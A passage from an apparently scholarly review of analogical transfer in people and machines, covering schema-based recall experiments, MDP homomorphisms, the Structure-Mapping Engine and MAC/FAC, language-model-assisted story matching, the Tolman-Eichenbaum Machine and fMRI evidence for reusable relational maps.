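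The dot product shows why a schema might be a better query. Suppose each story has 4 relational features and 12 surface features, all equally weighted, in a vector of length 1. Each feature then has the value 1/4. If a story is the query, an analogous story that shares only its relations scores 4 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 0.25, while a misleading story that shares only its surface features scores 0.75 and is recalled first. If the query is instead a schema that keeps only the 4 relations, each relation has the value 1/2. The analogous story then scores 4 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 0.5 and the misleading one scores 0.

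A schema is less powerful as a stored memory because surface matches can still outscore it. With the same numbers, a new story would match the schema at 0.5, twice its match with a single analogous story, but it would match a memory that shares its surface features at 0.75.

### Bringing back old memories

Gentner and colleagues tested the use of a schema as a query with 124 management consultants, who averaged about 15 years of work experience. They all read two cases about contingent contracts, agreements whose terms depend on a future event. Half compared the two cases, and half described each separately. The consultants then had to think of another example of the same principle, preferably from their own experience.

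Of those who had compared the cases, 63% produced an analogous example, against 42% of the others. Comparison also improved performance in a later practice negotiation, where 59% of the pairs who had compared the cases agreed on a contingent contract, against 33% of the other pairs.

Some consultants may have invented an example to fit the principle instead of remembering one. A further experiment therefore controlled what people had in memory. Undergraduates read seven negotiation cases, one of which involved a contingent contract, and spent half an hour on other tasks. They then read two new contingent contracts, either comparing them or considering them separately, and tried to recall the earlier case that matched best. The earlier contingent contract was recalled by 27% of those who compared the new ones and 6% of those who considered them separately. Comparison also reduced the share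 who recalled a case that was only superficially similar, from 78% to 30%.

This is good evidence that comparing two cases can help people recall an older memory that they wouldn't readily recall from either case alone. However, most people still failed to recall the right case, and the task explicitly asked them to search their memories.

A final experiment used the fortress story again, but its results are harder to interpret. Undergraduates read the story among other cases, then later tried to solve the tumour problem and a similar problem about putting out a fire. Of those who compared the two problems, 31% solved the tumour problem, against 5% of those who worked on the problems separately. But the comparison group also received a hint that one strategy would solve both, and they could have worked out that strategy from the problems alone. Similar shares of the two groups, 18% and 14%,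 said that the fortress story had come to mind.

People seldom compare cases unprompted. Only 17% of the consultants in the separate condition linked the two cases, although the cases appeared on consecutive pages. In another experiment, people who studied two cases separately recalled no better examples than people who studied only one. Gentner and colleagues also report that giving learners the principle along with an example did not produce transfer unless the learners were told to compare the two.

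### Does far transfer happen in people?

In 1993 the psychologist Douglas Detterman argued that transfer between dissimilar situations is rare, and that many apparent successes came from experiments in which researchers practically told people to transfer. On this view, a student who solves the tumour problem after a hint is following an instruction. The small number of students who solved it without a hint supports his view, particularly in the experiment with three stories.

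Even with the hint, the students still had to choose the right story, work out what the soldiers corresponded to and adapt the general's plan to rays. That is far transfer, although they didn't show that they could start it without a hint. In terms of Barnett and Ceci's taxonomy, the hint lowered the memory demands of the task.

Snoddy and Kurtz, in *Analogical Transfer and Recognition Memory in Relational Classification Learning*, offer evidence that people can transfer relational categories to a new domain without a hint. People learned to sort items into categories, then sorted items from a very different domain where the same relations defined the categories. They were more accurate than people who had not done the first task, even though the experimenters had said that the two tasks were unrelated. But in a memory test between the tasks, those who had learned the categories more often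 claimed to recognise items they had not seen. Snoddy and Kurtz take this as a sign that they had formed a schema, which fits new examples as well as old ones.

Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet have raised a different objection, based on meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. They looked at whether chess, music lessons or working-memory exercises improve abilities the training doesn't directly practise, such as general reasoning or school achievement. People improved at the trained task and often at similar ones, but the wider benefits were small or absent, especially in studies that compared trainees with people who had spent the time on another activity.

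This is strong evidence against the old theory of mental faculties that Thorndike and Woodworth tested, but it has much less bearing on analogies. A chess player has no particular relation to carry over to a reasoning test, whereas the fortress story contains the plan needed to solve the tumour problem. Broad training can fail to transfer even though people can apply a specific solution in an unfamiliar setting.

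Another reply is that most of these experiments test beginners on material they have just met. Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus review several studies in which people with more knowledge did better. In Laura Novick's experiments, the more expert mathematics students were more likely to recall an earlier problem with the same structure. They also recalled misleading problems that looked similar, but rejected them sooner. John Clement found that expert physicists often came up with structural analogies when working on hard problems. In another study, students who had trained intensively in the programming language LISP could recall problems with the right structure even when other problems looked more similar.

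A likely explanation is that experts describe different problems in the same terms. A physicist who thinks of both a swing and a vibrating spring as oscillators can use that shared feature to recall one when thinking about the other. An analogy that is distant for a beginner may therefore be fairly close for an expert. This fits the idea of learned similarity, but it also suggests that expertise will help most within the expert's own field.

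Experience with a principle isn't enough to ensure that people can recall an example of it. All the consultants knew of value billing, in which a firm charges a low basic fee plus a bonus that depends on results. This is a contingent contract, though consultants don't usually call it one. Yet more than half of those who considered the two cases separately failed to produce a full example of the principle from any source.

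People may also use distant analogies more often outside the laboratory. Isabelle Blanchette and Kevin Dunbar examined newspaper articles about the 1995 referendum on independence for Quebec and found that most of the analogies came from subjects other than politics. The writers could choose their own comparisons and knew the subjects they drew on, whereas a student in an experiment must find the one story the researcher has in mind. But newspapers contain only the analogies that writers thought of and decided to print, so counting them shows that people retrieve distant analogies without a hint, but not how often they miss a useful one.

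## Matching two situations by their relations

An agent can compare two situations directly and look for a mapping between them, instead of giving each one an embedding in advance. It must then determine whether the mapping preserves the relations and how to translate what worked in one situation to the other. Both questions have exact mathematical answers for tasks with states, actions and rewards.

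### When two tasks have the same structure

A Markov decision process describes a task by its states, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the expected reward. The probabilities and rewards depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

In *Approximate Homomorphisms*, Ravindran and Barto compare two such tasks using a homomorphism, a pair of maps that preserves rewards and transition probabilities. For transfer, the maps can run from a new task to a known one. The map f takes each state s of the new task to a state f(s) of the known task. The map g_s takes each action available in s to an action available in f(s), and it can differ from state to state. Together, the maps must cover every state and action of the known task.

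Let R(s, a) be the expected reward for action a in state s of the new task, and P(s, a, s′) the probability that this action leads to state s′. R′ and P′ are the same quantities in the known task. The maps form a homomorphism if, for all states and actions,

R′(f(s), g_s(a)) = R(s, a)

P′(f(s), g_s(a), f(s′)) = Σ P(s, a, s″)

where the sum runs over every state s″ that f maps to the same place as s′. In words, corresponding actions earn the same expected reward and lead to corresponding states with the same total probability.

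### A corridor and a shaft

Suppose an agent has learned to cross a corridor of three blue squares by moving east or west. A move succeeds with probability 0.9, and otherwise the agent stays where it is. Moving west from the first square has no effect. Reaching the last square earns a reward of 10 and ends the task, so the best policy (rule for choosing actions) is to always go east.

The new task takes place in a dark shaft, where the agent moves by pressing a circle or a square button. At the top, the circle takes it down to a left ledge with probability 0.5 or a right ledge with probability 0.4, and fails with probability 0.1. The square does nothing there. On the left ledge, the circle leads to the bottom and the square leads back to the top. On the right ledge, the buttons are reversed. Each move from a ledge succeeds with probability 0.9, and reaching the bottom earns 10 and ends the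 task.

The two tasks look nothing alike, but this mapping satisfies both conditions:

| Place in the shaft | Square in the corridor | Button for "east" | Button for "west" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | First | Circle | Square |
| Left ledge | Middle | Circle | Square |
| Right ledge | Middle | Square | Circle |
| Bottom | Last | Task over | Task over |

Going east from the first square leads to the middle one with probability 0.9. Pressing the circle at the top leads to one of the two ledges with probability 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. The expected reward for going east from the middle square is 0.9 × 10 = 9, the same as for pressing the correct button on either ledge.

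To use its corridor policy in the shaft, the agent finds the corridor square that corresponds to its position, looks up the best move there, and presses the button that corresponds to that move. It therefore presses the circle button at the top and on the left ledge, and the square button on the right ledge. Ravindran and Barto call this lifting the policy. When several buttons correspond to the same move, Ravindran and Barto divide the move's probability equally among those buttons.

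A policy that is optimal in the known task remains optimal when lifted to the new one. *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (2023) describes a broader result, in which the mapping preserves the value of every policy, not only the optimal one. *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) applies the same idea to the sequence of states produced by a single policy.

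The mapping has to translate actions separately for each state, because the same button has opposite effects on the two ledges. Ravindran and Barto give the example of a grid that is symmetric about a diagonal, where going east from one square is equivalent to going north from its mirror image. Without this translation, the grid could not be reduced to a smaller task.

The definition can be used to check whether a mapping is correct, but it doesn't provide a way to find one. An agent that knew every probability and reward in the shaft could check a mapping, but it could also work out the best policy without the corridor. Transfer saves effort only if the agent can guess the mapping from partial knowledge, perhaps after pressing a few buttons.

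### Almost the same structure

Few pairs of tasks satisfy the conditions exactly, so Ravindran and Barto also define an approximate homomorphism, which averages the rewards and probabilities of the actions it groups together. Let γ be the discount factor, meaning that a reward one step later counts γ times as much. The value lost by using the lifted policy is at most

(2 / (1 − γ)) × (K_r + (γ / (1 − γ)) × δ × K_p / 2)

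Here K_r is the largest difference between an action's expected reward and the average that replaces it. K_p is the largest total difference in transition probabilities, and δ is the range of rewards in the averaged task.

Suppose the button that leads down from the right ledge works with probability 0.85 instead of 0.9. The averaged task uses 0.875 for both ledges, so K_r is 0.25, K_p is 0.05 and δ is 8.75. If γ is 0.9, the upper bound on the loss is about 44, which is too loose to be useful because the agent can never earn more than 10. If γ is 0.5, the bound falls to about 1.9. The actual loss is zero in both cases because the best buttons are the same.

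Ravindran and Barto point out that the best policy depends only on how the actions rank, so an inaccurate model can still lead to the right choice. A small difference in structure can therefore be harmless even when the formula offers no useful guarantee.

### Water flow and heat flow

Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory of 1983 explains how people might draw analogies between situations they only partly understand. Under the theory, people match things in the two situations by the roles they play in shared relations, and prefer connected systems of relations to isolated facts. Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner (1989) turned the theory into a computer program in *The Structure-Mapping Engine*.

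Their standard example compares water flowing from a beaker to a vial with heat flowing from coffee to an ice cube. The program receives these facts in a formal language:

| Water | Heat |
|---|---|
| The pressure in the beaker is greater than in the vial | The temperature of the coffee is greater than that of the ice cube |
| Water flows from the beaker to the vial through a pipe | Heat flows from the coffee to the ice cube through a bar |
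| The pressure difference causes the flow | No cause given |
| The beaker's diameter is greater than the vial's | No diameters given |
| Water is a liquid with a flat top | Coffee is a liquid with a flat top |

The program first looks for local matches. Two relations can match only if they have the same name, so "flows" can match only "flows". Measurements with different names, such as pressure and temperature, can match if they occupy the same position in matching relations. Objects match if they play the same role, so the beaker matches the coffee and the pipe matches the bar. The program finds 14 local matches, some of which conflict. Water matches heat because both flow, but it also matches coffee because both are liquids.

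The program then combines local matches into larger mappings under two rules. Each item may correspond to only one item in the other situation, so water can't match both heat and coffee. If two relations match, the items they relate must also match, in the same order. This leaves three mappings: one based on pressure and flow, one based on diameter, and one that pairs water with coffee.

To choose between them, the program gives each local match a score and passes 80% of that score down to the things the match relates. The match between the pipe and the bar gets support only from the flow relation, and scores 0.63. The match between the beaker and the coffee gets 0.63 from the flow relation and 0.57 from each of the pressure and diameter comparisons, for a combined score of 1 − (0.37 × 0.43 × 0.43), or about 0.93. A match between two objects therefore scores highly when many matching relations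 support it, even if the objects look nothing alike.

Adding up the scores in each mapping gives 5.99 for pressure and flow, 3.94 for diameter, and 2.44 for water and coffee, according to *The Structure-Mapping Engine*. In the water description, a causal relation connects the pressure difference to the flow. In the winning mapping, both have counterparts in the heat description but the causal relation does not, so the program proposes that the temperature difference causes the heat to flow. Falkenhainer and colleagues call this a candidate inference.

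The inference goes beyond the facts that the program matched, so it can be false even if the match is sound. Ernest Rutherford compared the atom to the solar system, with electrons in the place of planets. The same mapping can suggest that gravity holds the electrons near the nucleus, but the force is electrical. A homomorphism rules out such errors because its conditions cover every state and action. The structure-mapping engine compares only the facts in its descriptions, and Falkenhainer and colleagues leave the testing of its inferences to other programs.

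Matching can also take a lot of computation. Suppose each situation has N facts of the same kind and no deeper relations connect them. Each fact in one situation can then match any fact in the other, which gives N! complete mappings, or about 3.6 million for ten facts. Relations that connect the facts rule out most of these mappings, and the examples in the 1989 paper usually took a few seconds. A later version keeps only one or two mappings and builds them greedily, adding the best compatible match at each step.

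### A cheap search first

Even a fast matcher would be too slow to compare a new situation with everything in a large memory. Forbus, Gentner and Law (1994) therefore start with a search that needs less computation. Their model is called MAC/FAC, for "many are called but few are chosen".

In the first stage, the program represents each situation as a content vector, which lists how many times each relation, measurement and attribute occurs in the situation's description. It scales the vectors to length 1 and takes the dot product of the new situation's vector with each stored one. It keeps the memory with the highest score and any others that score within 10% of it. In the second stage, the structure-mapping engine compares only these memories with the new situation, and again keeps the best match and any that score within 10% of it.

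Content vectors don't record who does what to whom. A description in which planets revolve around the sun has the same vector as one in which the sun revolves around the planets. The vectors for the solar system and the atom, as Forbus and colleagues describe them, have a dot product of about 0.69. When the solar system is in memory and the atom is the new situation, the solar system passes the first stage only if no other memory scores above about 0.77. A memory with a stronger superficial similarity to the atom could therefore eliminate the solar system before the program compares any relations.

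Forbus and colleagues tested the model on nine sets of the Karla the hawk stories, which they translated into formal descriptions. The table shows the average number of stories of each kind that the program returned per search. They ran one test with close matches in memory, which had the same characters and causes as the story used for the search, and another without them.

| Kind of stored story | After first stage | After second stage | After first stage, no close matches | After second stage, no close matches |
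|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close match | 0.78 | 0.78 | removed | removed |
| Same characters, different causes | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Analogy | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Same events only | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Story from another set | 1.33 | 0.22 | 1.11 | 0.11 |

Each search had one analogous story to find. When close matches were present, the first stage discarded that story in two thirds of searches. More analogies survived without close matches, as expected when the cut-off depends on the best score. In another test, the program used each analogous story to search for its original and found six of nine. The first stage discarded the other three.

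The program favoured the four related kinds of story in the same order as people did. This supports the idea that people search by content before they compare relations. But its memory held at most 36 stories, and Forbus and colleagues tried to reproduce only the order, not the percentages.

The results also depend on how the stories are described. One description of Karla's story includes more than twenty facts about individual things, for example that the feathers are soft and the crossbow is wooden. Every such fact affects the content vector. A designer who wanted better recall of analogies could leave out most of these facts, but would then have to decide in advance which details don't matter.

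### Games with renamed rules

Hinrichs and Forbus (2011), in *Transfer Learning through Analogy in Games*, used the structure-mapping engine to help an agent learn new games. In each game, a character had to escape from a maze or dungeon, for instance by building bridges, shooting enemies or using magical objects. The agent received the rules in a formal language, but nearly every term had a different name in each game, so the agent could not match "pick up" in one game with "pick up" in another by name.

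The agent learned its first game by experiment. For example, it might walk up to a snake to find out what would happen. This always killed the character but taught the agent to avoid snakes. After winning, the agent turned its moves into a plan with general steps, such as getting a weapon, killing the snake, taking the amulet and going to the exit. If one step failed in a new game, the agent could discard and relearn that step and keep the rest.

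The matcher normally requires relations to have identical names, so the renamed terms were a problem. Hinrichs and Forbus first had a program analyse the rules to find which terms stood for actions, quantities, positions and types of object. Then they used two methods to match different names.

Minimal ascension allows two terms to match if they belong to the same general category, as "scroll" and "potion" are both types of object. Metamapping compares the terms themselves and matches those that stand in similar relations. If reading a scroll affects the character's health in one game and drinking a potion does so in another, "read" can match "drink". The agent can then try a potion where its old plan used a scroll.

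Hinrichs and Forbus checked the matches by hand and found that 75% of those from minimal ascension and 59% of those from metamapping were correct. For pairs of games from different families, the figures fell to 24% for minimal ascension and 42% for metamapping.

An independent evaluator designed the final test and withheld the games until the researchers had stopped changing the system. The agent learned each of 34 new games both with and without experience of an earlier game. The benefit is the area between the two learning curves, as a percentage of the area of the box around them. A negative value means negative transfer.

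The average was 27.38 and was positive for every type of transfer the evaluator tested. Transfer worked especially well when two games had the same structure and differed only in their names. This is the same kind of problem as the corridor and the shaft, although the agent did not have to prove that its mapping was correct.

The benefit was much smaller between different families of games, but those results are weak evidence about how well matching works, because the agent mastered only one of the eight source games in that group and had nothing to transfer from the other seven. The agent also sometimes matched armour with a weapon, because neither game's rules included an action for putting on armour or wielding a weapon that would have distinguished them. These mismatches seldom caused trouble in play.

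The researchers also gave the agent the earlier game, so it never had to find a relevant one in memory. In previous work on the strategy game Freeciv, Hinrichs and Forbus let the agent retrieve its own past decisions with MAC/FAC. Experience of one city improved its first attempt at another by 36%, but only after they included bad decisions as examples of what to avoid. The cities were similar, so this was near transfer.

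### Where the descriptions come from

Most of these programs start from descriptions that someone has already written in relational form. In 1992 David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter objected that writing such descriptions is most of the work. In the heat example, whoever wrote "heat flows from the coffee to the ice cube" had already decided to treat heat as something that moves. Someone who wrote only that the coffee cools and the ice melts would have given the program no flow to match.

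Requiring matched relations to have the same name is still useful, because without that requirement almost any two situations could match. Forbus and colleagues point out that "Fred loves New York" has the same form as "General Motors sells cars", but the two aren't analogous. "Fred peddles popsicles" is analogous to the second sentence, because peddling is a kind of selling. A program can find that match by representing both verbs as selling, but it needs information about what the verbs have in common.

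A program can also revise its descriptions when they fail to match. Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025) list several ways to do this in *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*. The program can replace "the planet is smaller than the sun" with "the sun is larger than the planet", or group all the planets together so that they correspond to a group of electrons. But these changes only rearrange information already in the description, so they can't supply missing relations.

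Doumas, Puebla and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Relation Learning and Cross-Domain Generalization*, built a model that learns relations such as "left of" and "above" from simple images without anyone labelling them. The model represents a relation separately from the things it connects, so it can use the same relation for "the paddle is left of the ball" and "the ball is left of the paddle" while keeping track of which object is on the left.

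The model then used reinforcement learning to identify which relations mattered in the video game Breakout, where the player moves a paddle sideways along the bottom of the screen to hit a ball. One useful rule is to move the paddle right when it is left of the ball. In Pong, the paddle is at the side of the screen and moves up and down, so the corresponding rule is to move it up when it is below the ball. Doumas and colleagues report that the model used analogy to transfer what it had learned in Breakout to Pong on its first attempt.

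This answers part of the objection, since the model learned its own relations. But the two games are very similar, because both require a player to keep a paddle in line with a ball. Learning spatial relations from simple images is also much easier than learning that a bank loan and a rescue at sea both create a debt.

### Descriptions written by language models

Language models offer another source of descriptions, because they can read ordinary text and describe what happens in general terms. *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-Derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives* (Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) combines a language model with a structural matcher in a system called YARN. The model divides each story into events, then describes each event more abstractly. For example, "Johnny had too many projects" becomes "tasks workload", and the model also labels the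 event as a struggle and as the main event of the story.

The matcher uses embeddings of the descriptions to compare pairs of events from one story with pairs from the other. It then builds a one-to-one mapping greedily, starting with the best matches. YARN chooses the candidate story with the highest total score.

The first of two tests has 360 questions about very short stories, each with four options. The second has 1,096 questions about longer stories based on proverbs, each with two options. There, the correct story is either near (similar on the surface to the original) or far (different on the surface). The table shows the share of correct answers with the language model Qwen3-8B.

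| Method | Short stories | Proverbs, near | Proverbs, far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Language model compares events, answers directly | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Language model compares events, reasons step by step | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.42 |
| Matcher with original events | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| Matcher with general descriptions | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Matcher with general descriptions and labels such as "struggle" | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.47 |

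General descriptions raised the matcher's accuracy on far analogies from 0.24 to 0.46. Accuracy with the original events was well below chance because the wrong story was often more similar on the surface. The descriptions probably also captured some of the relations, since accuracy on near analogies stayed at 0.67. If they had only hidden the surface features, it should have fallen towards 0.50.

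Even so, the matcher did no better than guessing on far analogies. The hardest questions had a correct answer that looked different from the original story and a wrong answer that looked similar. With more abstract event descriptions, accuracy on these questions reached only 0.41, or 0.42 with a second language model, Llama-3.1-8B. Both models are small by 2026 standards, so these scores don't show how well the strongest models could describe the stories.

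Accuracy rose above chance on every type of proverb question only when Qwen reduced each story to a single phrase. With one phrase per story, there are no events left to align, so the matcher only measures the similarity of two embeddings. The best result on far analogies therefore came from recall by similarity, using more abstract descriptions. This supports the argument that far transfer can be near transfer in a better representation, but the test favours this approach because it counts two stories as analogous if they illustrate the same proverb. Recognising the moral can therefore be enough, without matching the events.

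Khojasteh and colleagues found errors at every step. The language model sometimes changed facts, for example by turning a neighbour who had just graduated into a worker. It also left out why events mattered, reducing "Lily told a joke" to "message speech" when she was using humour to cope with a difficulty. The embeddings wrongly treated "reward for hard work" and "rejection after hard work" as similar. Some stories illustrate the same proverb through opposite outcomes, so a matcher that looks for corresponding events can't recognise what they share.

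YARN also describes each story separately, so it has the same weakness as an embedding computed in advance. Khojasteh and colleagues suggest describing the two stories together, but for an agent with a large memory, that would be practical only for a short list of candidates.

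## Reusing a map of relations in a new environment

Comparing a new situation with old ones pair by pair is slow. If many environments share the same relations, an agent can instead learn those relations once, store them separately from the things they connect, and then learn only where things are in each new environment. Someone new to a city with a street grid doesn't know where the shops are, but knows that walking around a block leads back to the start.

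In *The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine*, Whittington, Muller and colleagues (2020) built a neural network that works this way. They named it after Edward Tolman, who argued that animals organise knowledge in a cognitive map, and Howard Eichenbaum, who studied memory for relations. The network follows a walk through a set of connected places, each containing an object picked at random from 45. At each step it receives the latest move and the object at the new place, and must predict the next object. It doesn't choose the moves and is never given a map.

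### Position, observation and binding

The model represents its position as a list of numbers, g. After a move a, it updates the list:

g_t = f(g_{t−1} + W_a g_{t−1})

W_a is a learned matrix for that move (for example, "north") and is the same in every place and environment. The function f keeps each number between −1 and 1. Because this calculation uses only the moves, the model can compute its location after a sequence of moves it has never made. Neuroscientists call this path integration.

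A second list, x, represents the object. The model compresses both lists, then binds them by multiplying every number in one by every number in the other:

p_t = f(g_t ⊗ x_t)

An entry of p is strongly active only when a particular feature of the position and a particular feature of the object occur together. The model stores these patterns in a memory matrix, M:

M_t = λM_{t−1} + η(p_t − p̂_t)(p_t + p̂_t)ᵀ

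Here p̂_t is the pattern the model predicted from its position, λ controls how slowly old bindings fade, and η controls how strongly the model stores new ones. If the prediction was exactly right, p_t equals p̂_t and the model adds nothing.

To predict an object, the model feeds its position code into M, passes the result through M several times to settle it on a stored pattern, and reads the object from that pattern. The model can also use M to recall places where it has seen the object in front of it, which lets it correct its position as small errors in path integration add up.

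The matrices W_a change slowly, as training reduces prediction errors across many environments. M changes at every step, and the model clears it on entering a new environment. Training therefore has to give each place its own position code, so that memories stay separate. The code must also be the same whichever route leads to the place, so that the model can find the memory again.

### A step never taken before

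A grid with a hand-made position code shows how the model can predict an object at the end of a new path. If the code is (column, row, 1) and f is left out, W_east turns the code for every square into (1, 0, 0), and adding this to the code increases the column by one. The matrices for the other moves work the same way.

| Move | Position code | Object | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0, 1) | Lamp | Stores the lamp at (0, 0, 1) |
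| East | (1, 0, 1) | Bucket | Stores the bucket at (1, 0, 1) |
| North | (1, 1, 1) | Ladder | Stores the ladder at (1, 1, 1) |
| West | (0, 1, 1) | Clock | Stores the clock at (0, 1, 1) |
| South | (0, 0, 1) | Not yet seen | Returns the lamp |

The agent has never stepped from the clock to the lamp, but it calculates that this step brings it back to the start and looks up what was there. An agent that remembered only which object followed which would have no record of this step.

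The advantage grows with the size of the environment. An eight-by-eight grid has 112 links between neighbouring squares. An agent can visit all 64 squares in 63 steps, and if it knows how grids work, it can then predict what lies at the end of the 49 links it hasn't taken. It still can't predict an object in a square it has never visited, because the objects are random.

The final lookup is recall by similarity, with the position code as the query. As with learned retrieval keys, the knowledge of structure is in the calculation that produces the query. Zheng and colleagues' agent reused a target's location from an earlier maze, but this model reuses only its knowledge of how moves combine.

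### Grids, rankings and families

On grids of 64 to 121 squares, the model typically needed 200 to 300 training environments to learn the structure and how to use its memory. In a new grid, it could then predict the object correctly on its second visit to a square, even when it arrived from a new direction. Its accuracy depended on the number of squares it had visited, not the number of links it had crossed.

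Whittington and colleagues also tested non-spatial structures. In a ranking of four to six items, a move was an instruction such as "three higher". Given new items in the order A > B > C > D > E, the model correctly identified B as three higher than E. In family trees of 15 or 31 people, there were ten moves, each a relation such as parent, sibling or niece. Given that Bob is Cat's brother and Cat is Fran's mother, the model identified Fran as Bob's niece.

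Families are harder than grids because the order of the moves matters. On a grid, east then north leads to the same square as north then east. In a family, a father's brother is an uncle, but a brother's father is usually one's own father. The learned matrices can represent this difference because multiplying by the same two matrices in a different order can give a different result.

These tests involve far transfer, since the relations stay the same while the objects or names change. But the structures were in-distribution, because Whittington and colleagues trained the model separately on each kind of structure and then tested it on new examples of the same kind. The moves also kept their labels, so "north" meant the same thing everywhere. In a homomorphism, by contrast, the actions of two tasks can have different names and need a translation.

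Rambaud, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *MapFormers*, trained transformers on a single stream of moves and objects without labelling which were which. The networks learned to treat objects as causing almost no movement, and to represent opposite moves as movements in opposite directions.

Rambaud and colleagues trained networks on grids 64 squares wide, then tested them on grids 128 squares wide with longer walks and more empty squares. On returning to a square, a standard four-layer transformer predicted the object there correctly 82% of the time in the familiar conditions and 68% in the new ones. The new networks scored 99% or more in both. When the researchers restricted one of the new networks to representing movement along one dimension, its scores fell to 66% and 62%. The built-in geometry therefore has to suit the environment. The symbols for the moves stayed the same between training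 and testing, so the networks never had to learn what an unfamiliar symbol meant.

### Decisions without a walk

On a walk, each position follows from the previous position and the move. *A Cognitive Model for Learning Abstract Relational Structures from Memory-Based Decision-Making Tasks* (Hosoya, 2024) uses a task without this continuity. The model had to learn a hidden ranking of seven images. Each trial presented two neighbours in the ranking, and the model chose whether one was higher or lower than the other and received a reward if it was right. The next pair could come from anywhere in the ranking.

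The model has a learned matrix for "higher" and another for "lower". Each matrix moves an abstract position one step along the ranking. A memory links these positions to images. To answer, the model looks up the position of each image and chooses the relation that best leads from one to the other.

In a new ranking, the model's first guesses about where the images belong are often wrong, and it has to be able to replace them. After a correct answer, if the address points to a single memory slot, the model changes that slot as follows:

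new content = old content + 0.7 × (image − old content)

One update leaves 30% of the old content, and a second update with the same image leaves 9%.

Hosoya trained the model on 600 rankings and tested it on 100 others, with images of different kinds of object. The model earned almost all the available rewards in both sets. A standard transformer and three recurrent networks, two of them with an external memory, did not generalise to the new images. Hosoya suggests that the transformer was too complex for such a small task, so its failure doesn't show that transformers in general can't learn rankings.

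The model could also compare images that were not neighbours, scoring about as well as people did in an earlier experiment. To do so, it had to learn that nothing ranks above the top image or below the bottom one. Without a training term that encouraged this, it did considerably worse.

Another version, with a memory that only added new associations, failed even in training. Hosoya treats this version as a form of the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, but that machine's published memory rule also subtracts wrongly predicted patterns, through the term −p̂p̂ᵀ. The result is therefore good evidence that this task requires a memory that can correct itself, but weaker evidence that the original machine's memory would fail.

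### Maps in the brain

Whittington and colleagues modelled their network on two neighbouring brain regions. The position code corresponds to part of the entorhinal cortex, where grid cells fire at regularly spaced points as an animal moves. The bindings correspond to the hippocampus, where place cells fire at particular locations. When an animal enters a new environment, grid cells keep their relationships to one another, while place cells seem to be reassigned at random.

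After training on spatial graphs, the network had units that resembled both grid cells and place cells. The model also predicts that if place cells bind objects to a position code, they can't be reassigned entirely at random in a new environment, because each should move to a spot where the same grid cells are active. Whittington and colleagues tested this with recordings from rats and mice in two environments, measuring how active each grid cell was at the spot where a place cell fired most. The correlation between environments was weak but close to the model's 0.31, at 0.32 in one data set and 0.27 in the other.

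Garvert, Dolan and Behrens (2017), in *A map of abstract relational knowledge in the human hippocampal–entorhinal cortex*, looked for a map of non-spatial relations. They showed 23 people sequences of 12 objects and asked them to judge each object's orientation. A hidden network of links determined which objects could follow one another. The next day, the participants lay in an fMRI scanner, which measures changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of brain activity, and saw seven of the objects in random order.

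The brain often responds less to an item that follows a similar one. In the entorhinal cortex, the response to an object was larger when more links separated it from the preceding object. The number of links predicted the response better than the time between the objects in training. Garvert and colleagues reconstructed a layout of the objects from the responses alone, and distances in this layout had a correlation of 0.65 with distances in the hidden network. No participant reported noticing any structure.

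A measure called communicability also fitted the brain responses well. If A is a table with a 1 for each pair of linked objects and a 0 for every other pair, then Aⁿ counts the routes of n steps between objects, and communicability is

C = Σ Aⁿ / n!

Two objects have high communicability if many short routes connect them. In a second group of 26 people, communicability predicted how quickly they responded to one object after another, but the number of links between the objects did not.

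Each participant learned only one network with one set of objects, so the experiment can't show whether the brain can reuse such a map. A learner that recorded which objects tended to follow others, directly or after several steps, could produce similar results without separating the structure from the objects.

*Transferring structural knowledge across cognitive maps in humans and models* (Mark, Moran and colleagues, 2020) tested reuse directly. On the first day, 30 people learned two networks of pictures arranged in a hexagonal grid, and another 30 learned networks made up of tightly linked groups. On the second day, everyone learned a hexagonal grid with new pictures, but the researchers never showed some of its links. They then asked which of two pictures was closer to a target. Both pictures were equally far from the target along the links participants had seen, so only someone who inferred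 a missing link could do better than chance.

People who had learned hexagonal grids the day before answered 54% correctly, compared with 50% for the others. The average difference was small because only some participants made the inference, but those who did were very reliable. At least some people had reused the structure they learned on the first day. A record of links between the new pictures can't explain the difference, since both groups had the same training on the second day.

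### The same pattern for different pictures

Mark, Schwartenbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible neural representations of abstract structural knowledge in the human entorhinal cortex*, later used fMRI to look for the reused structure in the brain. They trained 28 people on four networks of pictures over four days. Two networks were hexagonal grids, with 36 and 42 pictures, and two consisted of linked groups, with 35 and 42. Networks of the same kind had different pictures and different sizes, so their pictures could not be paired one to one.

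The researchers therefore compared patterns of activity across small regions of the brain. They identified patterns of points that tended to become more or less active together while a person viewed one network, then calculated how much of the activity during another network these patterns accounted for. If u is a pattern from the first network and A₂ holds the responses to the second, the amount is uᵀA₂A₂ᵀu. This comparison doesn't require matching the pictures in one network to those in the other.

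In the right entorhinal cortex, activity patterns from hexagonal grids explained more of the activity during hexagonal grids than patterns from the grouped networks did. This fits a position code that stays the same when the pictures and the size change. But half of the comparisons between hexagonal grids were between a grid and itself in a different scanning run, so the overall result doesn't isolate transfer from one grid to another.

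The researchers found no clear evidence of the same effect for networks of linked groups, although 26 of 28 participants had noticed the groups. They suggest that their method may be poorly suited to this structure, because most pictures in a group could produce the same response and leave little variation to measure. They also found a weak effect in the prefrontal cortex, which may be more involved when people are aware of a structure. The evidence for a reusable map in the entorhinal cortex is therefore stronger for structures that resemble space than for relations in general. It is also correlational, so it can't show that people use these patterns to make inferences.

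### A transition withheld from training

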